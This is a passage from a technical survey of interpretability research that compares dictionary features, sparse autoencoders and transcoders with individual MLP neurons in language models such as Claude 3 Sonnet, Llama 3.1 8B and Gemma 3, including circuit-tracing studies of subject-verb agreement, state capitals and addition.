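*x*′ = *Df* + *c*

Here *f* lists the activations of the entries, which researchers call features. *E* is the encoder's table of weights, with one row per feature. *D* is the decoder's table, with one column per feature, and each column is a direction of length 1. *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Training lowers the loss

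*L* = |*x* − *x*′|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

averaged over billions of activation vectors. The squared distance on the left is the reconstruction error, and the sum on the right is the sparsity penalty. The number *λ* sets how much each unit of feature activation adds to the loss. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features a little at every token, and nobody could read the result.

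Suppose a layer has three neurons, and their activations at one token are *x* = (1.2, 1.5, 0). The dictionary has four features. The encoder multiplies *x*'s overlap with each direction by 2 and subtracts 2, and *c* is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Overlap with *x* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Tax law | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Chess | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.90 | 0 |
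| Knitting | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.06 | 0 |

Only the wedding feature is active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 1.84 and gets (1.10, 1.47, 0), which is close to *x*. The reconstruction error is 0.01. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.184 and the total loss is 0.194. A dictionary with one entry per neuron would reconstruct *x* perfectly, but two entries would be active, with a combined activation of 2.7, so its loss would be 0.27. The loss is therefore lower here with a direction that combines two neurons.

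The method can learn a feature that corresponds to one neuron, but only if that lowers the training loss, because it doesn't assume that concepts line up with neurons. It assumes that the model represents concepts as directions, that their contributions add up, and that only a few are active at once. The toy model of superposition has these properties, but a large model may not always have them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some features could be multidimensional surfaces, which a dictionary could describe only by covering them with many separate entries.

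Other algorithms can solve the same mathematical problem more exactly. Bricken and colleagues worried that these might be too powerful and recover features the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so if it can separate two features, the model can probably separate them too.

### Features in a one-layer model

Anthropic turned to dictionaries after trying to build models whose neurons each had one meaning. SoLU was one attempt. In a more extreme attempt, the team trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

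Bricken and colleagues use a simple model to show why a neuron might respond to more than one concept. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts perfectly there but gives three tokens equal probability in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the contexts, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, even a language model without superposition might lack neurons for single concepts, and the team concluded that changing the architecture would not solve the problem.

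They then trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. The team studied one dictionary, with 4,096 features, most closely. One author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores ran from 0 to 14 and reflected how consistent the activating texts were, how specific the explanation was, and whether the effect on the next token made sense. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the scorer usually couldn't guess what a neuron represented.

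This comparison is fairer than the SoLU test because the scorer saw examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest, but it still relied on one person's judgment. Automated scoring, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote and tested the descriptions, gave the same ranking. When Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron made more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons (guessing would give 50%). Automated scores need some caution because features from a network with scrambled weights can also score well.

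The team also examined four features in detail: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They chose these because simple rules can recognise each kind of text, which let them check millions of tokens.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share is 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest. A neuron with a high probing score can fail this kind of test on ordinary text. The feature also affects the model's output. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the continuation fit the feature instead of the list.

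Someone inspecting neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed the Arabic script feature. Across the top 20 texts for each of the 512 neurons, only one example was in Arabic script. The neuron whose activations were most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The highest correlation between any neuron and the base64 feature was only 0.18, and for the Hebrew feature it was 0.1.

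Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and measured how many neurons each feature's direction used. For 4% of the features, a single neuron was enough to explain the feature well. Another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread over many. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of their own model from different starting weights. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the second model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the features are not just accidents of one training run.

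None of the four features is abstract, since a script or a data format is a property of the characters themselves. Bricken and colleagues compared their features with the CLIP neurons of Goh and colleagues. They found features for Australia, Canada and Africa that vaguely resembled CLIP's region neurons, and one somewhat like the Trump neuron but much narrower. They found nothing that clearly resembled CLIP's emotion neurons. A one-layer model may be too weak to represent emotions in a general way. The dictionary was also incomplete. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

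### Abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the vector at each position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. The team expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model, and the residual stream took less compute to work with than an MLP layer because it has fewer units.

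Sonnet also accepts images, so its features are only indirect evidence about text-only models. The team trained the dictionaries only on text, but some of the features also responded to images.

One of the most abstract features responds to errors in code. It fires when "right" is misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling occurs in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero, on text added to a number, and on a request to repeat a message −1 times, though these errors share no particular word. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" if an earlier line defined bar as addition, but not if bar multiplies. It even fires if bar only calls another function that does the adding.

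There are also features for sadness, inner conflict and sarcastic praise. Sadness was one of the concepts that Nanda proposed looking for in GPT-2 XL. To test whether Sonnet uses its sadness feature, the team gave it a short text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The text did not contain the word "sad". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much less likely "sad" became compared with "happy". The two features with the largest effects were the sadness feature and one that responds to people who want time to themselves.

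The team's steering experiments changed the output in more obvious ways:

| Feature | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | Sonnet described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times its maximum | Sonnet invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times its maximum | Sonnet gave the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
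| Addition | 5 times its maximum | Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |

These activations show that each direction has the expected effect on the output, but because they are far outside the normal range, they are weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths. The test with John is better evidence of that because it only removed activity that was already there.

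How strongly a feature activates is also a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answer. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the features that mattered most included one for the Los Angeles Lakers, which was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and one for California, which was 97th. Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows how someone who reads only the most active features could miss the important ones.

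Although these features are not single neurons, they meet another criterion for abstract neurons because they respond to very different wordings of the same concept. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments, much like the topic neurons in CLIP. The team found it harder to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, because they had no unbiased way to generate text about a concept.

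The team correlated a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it explained at most 9% of the variation in the feature's activation. The team also read the texts that activated some of the best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance to the features. Randomly chosen neurons were harder to explain than randomly chosen features, so the neurons didn't seem to represent a different set of clear concepts.

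### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. They had a standard procedure for such searches:

1. Give the model a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. Take the five features that are most active on the last token.
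3. Have Sonnet describe each of them from the texts that activate it.
4. Have a person judge whether any description is mainly about the concept or part of it.

This search could miss a feature that was only the sixth most active or that had a bad description, so 60% may be too low. But the missing features were mostly for concepts that text rarely mentions. The team repeated the search for four kinds of things: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each kind, they chose 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and very rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer things, and features began to appear at a similar frequency for all four kinds.

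A dictionary cannot cover as many concepts as it has entries, because training leaves some entries unused. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was not active on any of 10 million sample tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many live ones. Some features counted as dead may just have been very rare. A feature active on one token in 100 million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in the sample.

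The team found that, in all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature when the frequency of its name was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A dictionary with 12 million live features will therefore probably include a concept whose name occurs once in 12 million tokens. A concept whose name occurs once in 8 million tokens probably has a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

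By this rule, finding a feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, ten times as many features also require about ten times as much text. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise about a hundredfold. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

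These results make a failed search hard to interpret. A missing feature doesn't mean the model lacks the concept, since Sonnet knew all the boroughs. The reconstructed activity may still contain the concept, spread over several broader features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the pattern may also come from the model itself. The dictionaries' training text was very similar to Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, and Sonnet may have represented rare concepts less distinctly.

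The rule is about specific, named things, and the most abstract features were not hard to find. The features for sadness, errors in code and addition all came from the smallest dictionary. This fits the rule, because a broad concept can apply to many more tokens than any one name does. The team didn't measure how often such concepts occur, and they picked these examples because they were striking. Still, finding a feature for Christmas or sadness shouldn't require a dictionary with a billion features. A larger dictionary should mostly add features for minor places, obscure animals and other rare things.

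### How features split

A larger dictionary also splits concepts that a smaller one already had. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The later features were each about something more specific, and their directions were close to that of the original. OpenAI's guess that CLIP represents the city as a direction fits Sonnet too, but the number of directions depends on the size of the dictionary. Some features in the larger dictionaries, such as a group about earthquakes, had not split from any earlier feature.

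Bricken and colleagues, who named this feature splitting, traced an example in their one-layer model. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, while a dictionary with 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same text. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text. The example also shows how a dictionary can reveal features that nobody had thought to look for.

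Splitting can also turn general features into narrow ones. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text, such as physics or mathematics. Having separate features could help the model predict the next word, because the nouns that follow "the" in physics differ from those in mathematics. The split could also be a side effect of the sparsity penalty, which is smaller when a single feature represents "the" in physics than when one feature represents "the" and another represents physics.

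A general feature can also develop gaps. The Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", because a different feature covered it. Researchers later studied a related problem called feature absorption.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that models have many very specific features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. If so, the small dictionary's entry for San Francisco is a useful average of several features. Alternatively, there may be no fixed number of features, and a dictionary just divides a continuous range of meanings more or less finely. In either case, a researcher looking for a single Christmas feature may find it in a small dictionary but find only features for Christmas trees, carols and shopping in a large one. Gurnee and colleagues saw larger models divide a broad feature among several neurons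 in a similar way.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity but not how the layer calculates it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed what the second network has to reproduce. Their transcoder receives the input *x* of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

*T*(*x*) = *D* ReLU(*Ex* + *b*) + *c*

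*L* = |MLP(*x*) − *T*(*x*)|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

where *f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*). This is the formula for an ordinary MLP layer with many more hidden units, of which only a few are active at a time. A transcoder is therefore an attempt to build the layer that the model might have had if it had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The advantage is that researchers can follow a calculation from layer to layer. The direct effect of one feature on another in a later layer is the first feature's activation multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and the second feature's encoder weights. This overlap is the same for every text. Researchers can even use such overlaps to infer what a feature responds to without any top-activating examples. In GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate one first-layer feature. The highest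 were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to European surnames, especially Polish ones.

Transcoder features were about as easy to understand as autoencoder features in a small blind comparison on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The team found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

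Later dictionaries differ in how they keep most features inactive. The original penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it makes active features too weak. In the wedding example, an activation of 1.92 would have reconstructed *x* best, but the encoder gave 1.84. TopK dictionaries avoid the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest activations at each token. JumpReLU dictionaries set activations below a learned threshold to zero and leave the others unchanged.

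Researchers have also trained transcoders that cover several layers at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which reproduce the output of one MLP layer, from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. It uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each to study Qwen-3 models. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model arrives at its answers. A cross-layer transcoder can simplify a calculation spread over many layers, but the model may not perform the simplified version. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that sparsity penalties can favor cross-layer transcoders that skip steps the model actually takes.

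Researchers have applied these methods to models with at least 27 billion parameters, the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They have also applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and the later Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose sizes Anthropic has not published. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers used features to study how the model places line breaks.

### Features that turn out to be neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked whether transcoder features differ from neurons, using 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Neurons in these models multiply two quantities, so Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine above about 0.6 or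 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions would almost never match this closely.

Neuron features were rare in early layers and common in late ones. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of feature activations. In the late layers of the largest, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations. Part of this increase between models occurred because the larger models had more neurons while the dictionaries stayed the same size.

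This result seems to contradict the earlier ones because the studies measured different things. Nanda's 4% is a share of the features in a dictionary, and that share is similar in the smallest Gemma model. Neuron features account for most of the activity because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many layers and of attention, so there was less reason for its features to match any one neuron. A transcoder imitates a single MLP layer, so it is more likely to rediscover that layer's neurons. The pattern also fits the toy model of superposition, where rare features were the most likely to share neurons.

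Dictionaries should have the advantage on the rarer features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished text with the phrase from text without it. Given one text of each kind, the neurons ranked the text with the phrase higher 98.8% of the time on average. But in the text that activated each choice most strongly, the transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. The neurons responded to the phrases but mainly represented something else. In a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the neuron fired on the phrase in 20.1% of cases, which agrees with Herbst and colleagues' evidence that such models have more specific neurons.

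It is less certain that the other features belong to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights, and looked for features whose directions matched in both. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match. With a million, only 22,000 (about 2%) did. The layer itself has a similar number of units, 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. About half of the 22,000 matched features were neuron features.

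Making a dictionary 32 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features that a second training run would find again. This is a serious problem for the idea that larger dictionaries keep uncovering more of the model's own concepts. However, the test compares only the features' directions. Many of the unmatched features had stayed close to their random starting directions, so two of them could respond to the same concept and still fail the test. Bricken and colleagues found much better agreement between their two models when they compared activations.

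In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's examples, three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B become active when the model translates the Russian word for "red", but each of them also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. On the texts where one of these features is active, the neurons' activations form a cluster separate from their other uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that dictionaries can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, but they are unsure how far the model itself represents features such as "red".

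## Were single neurons judged by the wrong tests?

Only some of the tests were wrong. Researchers who traced how language models arrive at their answers often compared dictionary features with numbers in the MLP layer's output, each of which mixes the activity of every neuron in the layer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the neurons themselves and a less noisy measure of how much each one matters. They found that about 200 neurons could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that dictionary features had no clear advantage. A behaviour can therefore depend on few neurons, though each of them need not have a single meaning.

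### The layer's neurons and its output

Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and adds their contributions into one vector of 4,096 numbers. Earlier circuit studies used those 4,096 numbers as the "neurons" in their comparisons.

Suppose a single neuron tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. It adds to nearly all of the 4,096 numbers in the output, so each of those numbers mixes a little of the plural signal with contributions from thousands of other neurons. A researcher who looks only at the output would need a large share of the numbers to recover that signal. Also, no nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so nothing encourages features to line up with individual numbers.

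The discouraging BERT results from Bolukbasi and colleagues and from Baeumel and colleagues also concerned vector entries of this kind. But the criticism doesn't apply to the search of GPT-2 XL or to Anthropic's comparisons of features with neurons, which examined real MLP neurons and still found most of them hard to understand.

### What makes a good circuit

A circuit is a set of units and connections that accounts for how a model does one task. Arora and colleagues used a standard grammar benchmark in which the model must continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". Each phrase is paired with another that switches the subject between singular and plural, so the other verb form is correct. The measure of success, *m*, is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

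To test a circuit, the team let its units work normally and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

where the word in brackets says which units work normally: only the circuit, everything except the circuit, all units or none. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

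For example, suppose *m* is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every unit set to its average, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 3 for the rest of the model alone. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.5. The circuit can do most of the task, but the rest of the model can still do half of it, so the circuit leaves out units that matter.

### Giving each neuron its share of the credit

To build a small circuit, researchers need to know which neurons matter most. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one neuron's activation with its value on the twin phrase and runs the model again. With 458,752 neurons at each position, a phrase of five tokens would need more than two million runs. A common shortcut estimates the effect of each replacement from a slope:

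credit = (change in activation) × (slope of *m* with respect to the activation)

One backward pass gives all the slopes. But a slope describes only very small changes, and in a deep network the slope can change considerably over a short distance. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several intermediate activations, much as Dai and colleagues did in their search for knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which takes ten backward passes and still gives noisy results.

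Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, instead simplified the network before calculating the slopes. RelP, short for relevance patching, runs the model normally on a text and then treats several quantities as constants: the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor by which each activation function scales its input. The simplified network consists mostly of weighted sums, whose slopes don't depend on their inputs.

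The exception is the multiplication inside the neurons of newer models. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, the slope method gives each input a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the neuron's activation of 6. Without this correction, credit would double each time it passed back through an MLP layer, and after ten layers it would be 1,024 times too large.

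Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the simple slope method and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the credit across each output vector, so this is evidence about whole layers rather than individual neurons. In another test, on dictionary features in a small Pythia model, RelP was only about as accurate as Integrated Gradients but took less computation.

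RelP is still an approximation, but its errors should not make the neurons look better than they are. Arora and colleagues used it only to choose the circuits, then measured faithfulness and completeness in the original model on held-out phrases, so a bad ranking would have made the circuits score worse.

### Verbs that agree with their subjects

The benchmark has four types of phrase, each with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. With Integrated Gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of equal quality made from the numbers in the MLP output. Dictionary features still did somewhat better than neurons, but that gap closed when the team switched to RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count treats the same neuron at two text positions as two neurons, so the number of distinct neurons may be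 lower.

Comparing neurons with MLP outputs gave similar results in two Gemma 2 models, and neurons kept their advantage when the team found circuits without the twin phrases. Neurons also capture all of a layer's activity. A dictionary never reproduces that activity exactly, so the team let dictionary circuits include the error as an extra unit, which nobody can interpret.

This is good evidence that neurons should be included in such comparisons, but grammatical number is an easy case for them. It affects almost every English sentence, and the toy model of superposition predicts that common, useful features are the most likely to have their own neurons. The test therefore provides little evidence about rarer concepts such as Christmas. The circuit connecting a small set of neurons can also be complicated. When the team removed connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections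 to reach 80% faithfulness.

Some of the neurons in the circuits are fairly general. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, including abbreviations such as the English "EVs".

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues next studied a task that involves concepts instead of grammar. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers had already used a cross-layer transcoder to trace the same reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

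The team kept every neuron whose credit was at least 0.5% of the combined scores of the five most likely answers. They left out 12 neurons that were active on every task and so seemed to carry no specific information. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The team read Transluce's automatic descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

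They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name a different state's capital. The two "Texas" neurons therefore affect which state the model uses, but not whether it answers with a capital.

One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a large effect by itself. It is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The team varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value on all 50 questions, whereas the Dallas steering did not cover the whole set. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so this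 is much stronger evidence that a model uses one neuron for something recognisable.

It's unclear whether this neuron is abstract. It seems to help the model answer with a capital, whichever capital that is. But all 50 questions have the same form, so the results don't show whether the neuron would also respond to "the seat of government" or to a question in French, or what else makes it fire in ordinary text.

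Some of the neurons also don't match their group names. The description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Llama may represent Dallas as a combination of neurons for related places. The team also chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, and they knew which six categories Anthropic had found. The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, 91% of the total. The steering results are evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but they don't show whether a typical neuron in the circuit has a clear meaning.

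### Neurons that work across languages and tasks

A test with opposites gives evidence closer to that for CLIP's neurons. Arora and colleagues used 54 prompts to ask Llama for the opposite of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages. One neuron in layer 16 received more credit on each of the nine prompts about "hot" than on any of the other 45. If the ranking were random, the chance of this would be about one in 5.3 billion, so a search of several hundred thousand neurons would be very unlikely to find such a neuron by accident. Another neuron, in layer 14, separated all 18 prompts about "hot" or "cold" from the rest in the same way.

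The languages included Chinese, Russian, Hindi and Arabic. Goh and colleagues had found no case in which CLIP connected words in a non-Latin script with their meanings, so by this measure the "hot" neuron in a text-only model is more general than CLIP's neurons. It plays only a small part in the calculation, receiving an average of 1.7% of the credit on the prompts about "hot". The test covered six adjectives, which isn't enough to tell whether the neuron also fires on unrelated things, such as spicy food or stolen goods. The team found tens of neurons for particular words or for properties such as temperature, but none that represented opposites in general.

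They also traced 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and found neurons for the last digit of the sum. One neuron in layer 21 received credit almost only when the sum ended in 1, as in 38 + 43 or 20 + 51. Its negative activations are the ones that matter for addition, but their automatic description is about the word "and" before a list. Most of these neurons' descriptions mention numbers or dates but not the last digit, which is easy to see when examining the neurons' role in addition. As a check, the team looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing the sum by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for 2 and one for 5, where the remainder depends only on the last digit, and none for the other numbers.

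*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that perform much of the computation for addition. When all the other neurons in that layer were set to zero, the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The model also uses 16 of the 28 for calculations with months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. These neurons have a general role that covers both "7 + 5" and questions about the calendar, but they perform it as a group. The researchers chose the cut-off for including a neuron by eye, so the exact neuron counts depend partly on their judgement.

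### Describing circuits without choosing neurons by hand

The hand-picking in the Dallas example is a weakness that the same team tried to remove. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, present a system that traces a circuit, sorts its neurons into groups and describes each group automatically:

1. For each neuron, the system measures how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.
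2. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects.
3. A language model describes each group from these measurements, and the system keeps the description that predicts them best.

A neuron's firing often depends on distant text. In a random sample of Llama's neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. A person who reads only the words near where a neuron fires can easily miss why it fired, especially in the middle layers, where earlier searches had found the most abstract neurons.

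On groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, the system's descriptions of what activates the neurons scored 0.774 on average, against 0.779 for a human expert's. Its descriptions of how the neurons affect the answer scored 0.812, against 0.648 for the expert's. The team then let the system form 64 groups from all 50 questions and switched off one group at a time:

| Group switched off | Llama's most likely answers about Dallas |
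|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "Las Vegas Nevada" | Austin 96.9%, Texas 1.4% |

The main result therefore held without the hand-picking. But most groups had little effect on their own, and "Dallas Texas" may be an unusually clear case. When the team switched off the "Los Angeles California" group on a question whose answer is Sacramento, the model still gave that answer a probability of 89.1%, only slightly lower than when the team switched off unrelated groups. The model may have other ways of getting from Los Angeles to California, perhaps through neurons that the system put in different groups.

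The team also applied the system to a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off a group of 13 neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although more of the answers were incoherent. The neurons fire on the word "pills" and seem to steer the model towards a safe answer. They clearly affect the model's answers, but because they depend on one word, they are weak evidence of an abstract concept of danger.

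### Neurons with two jobs

In newer models, one neuron can respond to two different patterns because its activation, Swish(*g*) × *u*, depends on two weighted sums of the input. When *g* is large and positive, this is close to

*gu* = (*g* + *u*)²/4 − (*g* − *u*)²/4

A strong positive activation therefore needs a large *g* + *u*, and a strong negative one needs a large *g* − *u*. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that *g* + *u* and *g* − *u* depend on nearly perpendicular input directions, so a neuron can detect one pattern with positive activations, which add its output vector, and an unrelated pattern with negative activations, which subtract it. In the grammar circuits, for example, a neuron in layer 30 fires positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A test that ignores the sign would classify this neuron as polysemantic, even if each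 sign had a single meaning.

Separating the signs may not be enough, so GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's tool, also separates the signs of *g* and *u*. For their "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, *g* was positive and *u* negative in 67.7% of cases, which makes the neuron lower the score for "again". The strongest of these cases usually came just before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Gerstner and Schütze had expected *g* and *u* to have the same sign most of the time, because the neuron's weights for the two are very similar.

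Gerstner and Schütze examined only a few neurons closely, so it is unknown how many behave like this. GLUScope keeps just the 16 strongest examples for each measurement, so it can still miss a broad concept that activates a neuron weakly.

### The reply from dictionary researchers

Shabalin and Piotrowski, who work on dictionaries, agreed with much of the case for neurons. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B at each token. At first, this did worse than replacing the layers with transcoders. They then trained a single table of weights to correct the neurons' output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the layers' outputs still differed more from the originals. They concluded that some of what transcoders reproduce has no effect on the model's behaviour.

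They also compared how the real layer and a transcoder respond to small changes in the input, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that closely match single neurons scored the same on their own, while all the others together scored about 0.05, so the features that copy neurons account for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the layer's calculation. This test covers only small changes, and a feature could still describe a real concept without matching the layer's response to them.

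In one example, they looked for distress-related neurons in Gemma 3 27B, using a prompt based on conversations in which users repeatedly reject the model's answers to impossible puzzles. They found neurons that seemed to respond to apologies and distress. These neurons are closer to CLIP's emotion neurons than anything in the grammar or geography tasks, but they were selected by a language model asked to find neurons that fitted those topics, so they have the same weakness as the hand-picked Dallas neurons.

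The main disagreement is about the weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. On the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. A single neuron's weaker activations often formed several groups, each with a clear theme.

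## Did the models improve, or did the methods?

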